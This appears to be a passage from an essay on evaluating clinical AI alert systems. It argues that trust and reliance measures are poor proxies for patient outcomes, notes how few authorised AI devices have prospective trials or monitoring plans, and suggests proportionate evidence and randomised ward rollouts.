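Most studies measure something quicker to observe than patients' outcomes. Sivaraman and colleagues group the usual measures as trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. They argue that these are poor guides to usefulness, partly because the studies often give the AI a role it won't have in practice. A clinician may take a recommendation seriously in an experiment, but the same recommendation is unnecessary on a ward if it appears after the doctor has placed the order. The measures also leave out unplanned uses, such as helping a doctor explain a risk to a patient or justify a decision to colleagues.

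Unflagged patients could also be harmed even if all four measures were high. Staff could trust the ward's alerts, act on them promptly and treat flagged patients correctly while 16 more events occurred among unflagged patients. Sivaraman and colleagues would reserve the measures for studies that reproduce clinicians' real work, and warn against applying results from one AI role, such as a second opinion, to another, such as an alert.

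A practical objection to trials is that they are too slow and expensive for models that change every year. CONCERN's trial ended in 2022, but its results did not appear in a journal until 2025. Few developers attempt anything similar. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) describes an analysis of 1,357 AI devices authorised in the United States, many of which aren't risk scores. Of these devices, 2.5% had links to registered prospective trials and three had been evaluated for clinical effectiveness. Even plans for monitoring are rare. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that found them for only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA.

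*AI as an intervention* accepts that trials are expensive and recommends making more use of cheaper evidence first, through silent trials and statistical estimates, based on past records, of how a model would have affected patients. This evidence would keep weak products out of trials, but it wouldn't show how nurses behave after six months of alerts.

The argument from speed is also weaker for some updates than for others. If a new version flags nearly the same patients through the same alert, much of what an earlier trial found about how staff respond probably still holds, and checking the new version's accuracy may be enough. A version that flags different patients, or twice as many, could change how staff respond. Abou Mrad and colleagues suggest matching the evidence to the possible harm, the number of patients affected and how easily the change can be undone. For a small, low-risk change,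 they would accept a blinded comparison on past cases and a monitored launch. A broad, risky, hard-to-reverse change would need a test in real care, with rules set in advance for withdrawing it.

Hospitals could also make trials cheaper by building them into launches they already plan. A hospital system that can't install an update everywhere on the same day could choose the order of its wards at random. This would cost very little, and the record system already collects data on deaths, transfers and the times of nurses' checks. One hospital would rarely have enough wards for a conclusive trial, but many hospitals buy the same few products, so they could combine their results.
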